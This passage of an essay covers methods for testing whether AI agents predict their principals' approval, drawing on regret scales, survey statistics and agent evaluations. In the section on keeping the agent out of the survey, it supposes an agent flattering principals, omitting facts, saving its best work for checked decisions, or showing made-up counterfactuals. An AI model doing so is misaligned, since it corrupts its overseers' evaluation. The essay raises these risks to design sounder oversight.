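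Hathidara's results show why a simple baseline is useful. The table gives the chance that a step from a successful attempt scored higher than a step from a failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The baseline formula uses only the number of steps the model had taken and how much it had written.

| Environment | Trained model's confidence | Formula using steps and length |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (text game) | 0.681 | 0.787 |
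| TextWorld (text game) | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| WebShop (simulated store) | 0.850 | 0.799 |

The formula did better in both games, probably because failed attempts take longer. The model's confidence still predicted success after Hathidara removed the effects of steps and length, so the model had learned something beyond these. But in further tests on live games, it was mainly good at recognising which tasks it would fail, and much worse at telling which of several attempts at the same task would succeed.

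An agent that forecasts approval could easily have the same weakness. It may learn that people like reminders and dislike unexpected emails, and so score well on a test that includes both, while being unable to predict which of two emails its principal would prefer. To check for this, researchers would have to compare its forecasts for similar actions taken for the same principal.

Testers should also check that an agent's forecasts change when people's reactions do. In *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), people played a six-round game with each of five AI agents that had different personalities, and chose in every round whether to cooperate. They cooperated more with the agreeable agent than with the extraverted one, but language models' predictions of their choices barely differed between the two. A model like this might predict a principal's verdicts well on average and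 still be wrong when she would forgive one assistant for a mistake but not another.

### When nobody complains

All these scores require verdicts from principals, and most principals won't give one unless asked. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 purchases and receives 40 complaints. If it counts silence as approval, it will calculate an approval rate of 96%. But if only one in five unhappy people complains, 200 were unhappy and the true rate is 80%.

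Drug regulators face the same problem with side effects. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against estimating how common a side effect is from the reports people happen to send in. An agent can address the problem by drawing a random sample of its decisions, asking the principal about each one, and sending reminders when there is no reply. Any answers still missing count as unknown, so the result is a range, like the ranges for the psychiatric patients who dropped out of follow-up studies.

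Even a complete sample without a single regret leaves some room for doubt. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the highest rate that is still plausible when an event has not occurred in any of *n* independent cases:

upper limit = 1 − α^(1/*n*),

with α = 0.05 for 95% confidence. If 300 sampled principals all answer and none has any regret, the limit is

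1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

or about 1%. The reasoning is that if 1% of principals did have regrets, a random sample of 300 would include none of them only 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9% of the time. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answer and is easier to remember.

A regret rate of 1% may be fine for restaurant bookings, but for an agent that makes a million decisions a day it would mean 10,000 regrets a day, and the sample can't rule that out. The formula also assumes that everyone answers. If 15 of the 300 never reply, all 15 might be unhappy, which is 5% of the sample. It assumes that the cases are independent too, but 300 decisions made for one easy-going traveller mostly show what she is like.

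When a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they followed, and for how long. A survey on the morning after 300 purchases would cover many purchases but could miss regret that develops later.

### Actions the agent never took

The survey sample should come from all the actions the agent considered, including those it dropped and those the principal refused. Most surveys would cover only what the agent did. Suppose it considers 1,000 actions and carries out the 600 it is most confident about, and principals endorse 90% of those. If they would also have endorsed 70% of the other 400, the agent has passed up 280 useful actions, but a survey of completed actions would show only the 90% endorsement rate.

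When nobody took the action, the principal can only imagine how it would have turned out, so her answer is another forecast, with the usual errors. A more reliable method is to decide some close cases at random, if she agrees beforehand and mistakes would do little harm. That rules out decisions about resuscitation, but the agent could, for example, make a random tenth of the restaurant bookings it would normally have dropped. Her verdict on each one would then represent ten such bookings.

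### Luck, memory and changing standards

People rate the same decision lower when it ends badly, so a verdict on a real result partly reflects luck. To measure this, one group of judges can rate the decision from the agent's record without learning the result, while a second group rates it knowing the result too. If the two groups differ only about the nights when the airline restored the flight, the difference is the effect of luck.

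The judges who don't know the result can say whether buying the seat was sensible, but not whether the traveller endorses it. Her own verdict is uninfluenced by the result only if someone asks her before she reads the airline's notice.

Memory is a less obvious problem. Meyvis, Ratner and Levav asked people how they would feel if their football team or presidential candidate lost (*Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?*, 2010). Afterwards, they asked how people felt and what they remembered predicting.

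| Event | Predicted | Felt | Remembered predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Bowl loss, 19 fans (scale of 1 to 7) | 3.95 | 4.89 | 4.47 |
| McCain's defeat in 2008, 73 supporters (scale of 1 to 9) | 1.89 | 2.73 | 2.44 |

Both groups felt better than they had expected, and both remembered their forecasts as more accurate than they had been. In another experiment, students tried to recall how happy they had expected to be if Barack Obama won his party's nomination. Those listening to sombre music by Mahler remembered gloomier expectations than those listening to cheerful Mozart. The difference was only just significant in this sample of 52 students, but it fits the other results.

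Similarly, once people learn how something turned out, they tend to remember having thought it more likely than they did, which psychologists call hindsight bias. So if someone asks the traveller in a month what she would have wanted at three in the morning, her answer will probably drift towards how she feels about the ticket by then. She may sincerely remember that she never wanted anyone to spend that much.

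The agent can address this by recording the traveller's instructions and expectations when she gives them. In the last experiment by Meyvis and colleagues, students who saw their earlier forecasts again were more likely to learn from their mistakes. But if the traveller sees her old instructions before she gives her verdict, she may try to make it consistent with them. It is safer to ask for her verdict first, then show her the record, ask whether she wants to change her verdict, and keep both answers.

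Her standards may also rise as she gets used to good service, so that work she rated 4 out of 5 in January gets a 3 in December. Each survey could detect this by including the same few described cases. If her rating of these cases falls by a point, a similar fall in the assistant's ratings doesn't mean that its work has got worse.

### Keeping the agent out of the survey

An agent shouldn't be the one to ask the principal to judge its decisions, since it could choose flattering words or leave out facts such as the airline's notice. Someone else should send the questions, in fixed wording, after telling the principal the main facts. That person should choose which decisions to check only after the agent has acted, so that the agent can't save its best work for the decisions it expects to be checked.

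Hindsight ratings based on simulated consequences need a simulator that the agent doesn't control. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people aged 18 to 28 who were torn between two options, such as graduate school and a job. Some of them talked to an AI-generated version of themselves, 30 years older, who had supposedly lived with one of the options. They moved towards that option more often than people who had only imagined their future, even though the older self's life was invented and so taught them nothing about how the option would really turn out. An agent that can show its principal a made-up account of what would have happened otherwise can probably change her verdict in the same way.

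A separate survey can't undo any influence the agent has already had on what a user wants, but a comparison group could reveal it. Researchers would randomly assign some people to use the agent and others to manage without it, then after a year ask both groups to judge descriptions of the same purchases. If the agent's users were much more likely than the others to approve of a $600 ticket, part of the agent's approval rate would come from its influence on them.

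### The Decision Regret Scale

Medical researchers have a standard questionnaire, the Decision Regret Scale, for measuring how people later judge a decision. Respondents rate five statements from 1 ("strongly agree") to 5 ("strongly disagree"): that the decision was right, that they regret the choice, that they would make the same choice again, that the choice did them a lot of harm, and that the decision was wise.

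*More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* gives the full scoring rule. The researcher reverses the answers about regret and harm, so that a higher number always means more regret, and then calculates

score = 25 × (average answer − 1).

The score runs from 0 for no regret to 100. The scoring rule is easy to get wrong. The short version of the rule in PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions*, a page that offers the scale to researchers, leaves out the reversal and adds up the items instead of averaging them. Following it literally would give a patient with no regret a score of 200.

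Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues tested the questionnaire on four groups of patients who had made different decisions (*Validation of a Decision Regret Scale*, 2003). The five answers were consistent with one another, with a Cronbach's alpha (a measure of this consistency, with a maximum of 1) between 0.81 and 0.92. Patients with more regret were less satisfied with their decision (correlations from −0.40 to −0.60) and had felt more conflict about it (0.31 to 0.52).

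The scale hasn't always been as reliable since. In *Decision‐Making Readiness and Its Influencing Factors Among Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Chemotherapy*, alpha was only 0.401, so the five answers were weakly related to one another. The original validation didn't check whether people give similar answers on a second occasion. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale* and found a correlation of 0.71 between the two occasions. By a standard formula, even a perfect forecast of someone's underlying regret would then correlate at only about 0.84 (√0.71) with a single score.

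For someone studying agents, the bigger problem is that the score combines five statements that don't all measure the same thing. The one about harm concerns the outcome, while the one about choosing the same again is closer to decision regret. Brehaut and colleagues also found that patients with a better quality of life reported somewhat less regret. Good decisions may have made their lives better, or people whose lives went well may have looked back on their decisions more kindly.

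None of the statements is about delegation. PhenX Toolkit recommends the scale for a single decision "that the respondent made", but the traveller didn't make this one. If the flight stayed cancelled and the seat got her home, she could still be angry that nobody woke her to ask. She might strongly agree that she would choose the same again and strongly disagree that the choice did her harm. She might also agree that the purchase was right and wise, and be neutral about regretting it. Her score would then be 20 out of 100, which researchers usually class as mild regret and which would hardly reflect her anger.

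Researchers have used the scale in new settings without closing this gap. Diotaiuti and colleagues tried it on 2,534 Italian students with everyday choices, such as watching a film or cleaning the house, but the choices were hypothetical and the students' own. Pochampally and colleagues wrote new questions for their OpenClaw experiment because they found no existing questionnaire that measured whether someone wanted to approve a particular action. OHRI's *Decision Regret Scale*, the scale's official page, allows free use but no changes beyond naming the decision. A researcher studying delegation would therefore need to leave the five statements unchanged and add separate ones, such as "I wish the agent had asked me first."

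### Two evaluations that use later outcomes

Two AI evaluations from late 2026 carry out parts of this test. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents eight tasks and replayed weeks of recorded news, market prices and social media posts to them in the original order. It scored the agents against what actually happened.

In the task closest to a calibration test, agents gave probabilities for 60 questions from a prediction market, such as who would win an election, and could revise them as news came in. Jin and colleagues turned the Brier score into a skill score:

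skill = 1 − (agent's Brier score / baseline's Brier score).

The baseline always forecast 20%, the share of resolved questions whose answer was yes. A perfect agent scores 1, one that matches the baseline scores 0, and one that always forecasts 50% scores −0.56.

The best result was 0.34, from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 terra. Jin and colleagues tested eight models with three ways of deciding when to wake up and check the news, and the average was below 0 in 17 of the 24 combinations. The baseline had an unfair advantage, since the 20% came from results that the agents couldn't know in advance. Most of the models were also cheap. Even so, agents on the schedule that woke them most often repeatedly pushed their probabilities towards 0 or 1 and made many overconfident mistakes, a pattern relevant to any agent that keeps revising its forecasts.

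In another task, which came a little closer to predicting approval, agents had to pick Reddit posts that would have at least 50 comments a day later. They could see within hours how their earlier picks were doing. Running three copies of an agent and following whichever had done best so far raised the average score in all six comparisons. But people also comment on posts they hate, so a post with many comments isn't necessarily one its readers approve of.

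*Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions* (Chen and Cheng, 2026) studied how an agent with little storage should learn what to remember. In one simulation, the agent could keep only one of two notes about whether a customer was entitled to a refund. To learn which note was more useful, it made random choices in 600 cases and waited for the results, but only 273 arrived in time.

Chen and Cheng compared a rule that learned from prediction errors with one that learned from the cost of the resulting actions. In the main comparison, the first rule had the better Brier score (0.173 against 0.192). The second had the lower total cost (1,249 against 1,337), though this difference could be due to chance. A rule can do better on one measure and worse on the other because some mistakes cost much more than others. An evaluation of approval predictions should therefore report both the Brier score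 and the cost of the agent's mistakes to its principals.

Another simulation shows how missing results can make a comparison impossible. An agent checked batches of goods and could release a batch, hold it back, or test it again. The ordinary records showed whether a batch was sound only if the agent had tested it again. Although the simulation chose at random what the agent remembered, 12 of the 18 combinations of situation and memory had no results. In one situation, the records fitted a 10% chance that a batch was sound just as well as a 90% chance. Holding the batch would be better at 10%, with an average loss of 0.3 compared with 7.2 for releasing it, but releasing would be better at 90%, with an average loss of 0.8 compared with 2.7. More records of the same kind wouldn't have settled whether to release or hold the batch.

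Random checks supplied the missing results. After 1,494 of them, the cost of the agent's mistakes on 5,120 other batches fell by 20.2%, from 6,001 to 4,790. But the checks cost 1,793, more than the 1,211 they saved. If the saving per batch had continued, it would have covered the cost of the checks after about 7,600 batches. Surveys of principals also take people's time, so they make more sense for an agent that will make thousands of similar decisions than for one that books a single trip.

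| Part of the test | Jin and colleagues | Chen and Cheng |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the result | Probabilities in one task, dated claims or picks in others | Estimates of eligibility and cost |
| Check against later results | Yes, from real records | Yes, in simulations, with some results late or missing |
| Simple comparison | The base rate, in the forecasting task | Simpler rules for what to remember |
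| Options the agent passed over | Missed events count against it | Random choices and random checks |
| Principal's verdict | None | None |

The last row matters most for predicting approval. An election result or a customer's right to a refund is a settled fact that scorers can look up without asking a user. An agent that did well on such tasks might estimate very accurately the chance that the airline will restore the flight, but it would still have to predict how much the traveller minds losing $600, which neither evaluation tests. Unlike a principal, the recorded world in *ReLiveGym* also can't react to the agent.

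### Verdicts that never come

Some predictions of approval or regret can't be checked because the person will never be able to give a verdict. A patient who dies or never regains consciousness can't say whether his wife chose well for him, and someone who took a job in Lisbon over one in Oslo can't report how she would have judged ten years in Oslo.

Researchers sometimes measure the surrogate's regret instead. *Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers* measured it in people who had decided for patients with prolonged disorders of consciousness. *Assessing decision regret in caregivers of deceased German people with cancer* tested a version of the Decision Regret Scale written for relatives. These measures are useful for studying how deciding affects the surrogate, but they don't replace the patient's own judgment of the decision, since a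 widow may bitterly regret a choice her husband would have endorsed or be at peace with one he would have hated.

There is also little research on relatives where it would matter most. *Reviewing next of kin regrets in surgical decision-making* (Maillard, Beckmann and colleagues, 2023) found 23 studies of relatives' regret after someone's surgery. Thirteen used the original scale, which researchers had validated only for patients. Eighteen were about children, and none looked specifically at elderly or frail patients.

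What remains is indirect evidence in two steps. Researchers can test how well a surrogate or a program predicts what competent patients say they would want. They can also follow patients who recover and see how often what they said beforehand matches their later verdict. Suppose, as an illustration, that the predictor matches patients' stated wishes 75% of the time, and that stated wishes match later verdicts 80% of the time. If both are yes-or-no answers and the errors are independent, the prediction will match the later verdict

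0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 65%

of the time. The second term is there because two errors can cancel out.

The 80% can come only from patients who recover well enough to answer, and they may not be typical, as with the psychiatric patients who regained capacity. For some illnesses, people who live with the condition can help supply the missing evidence. No one in a permanent coma can describe it or recover from it, so only the first step is possible, and it can show at most that a predictor matches what people say beforehand about being in a coma.
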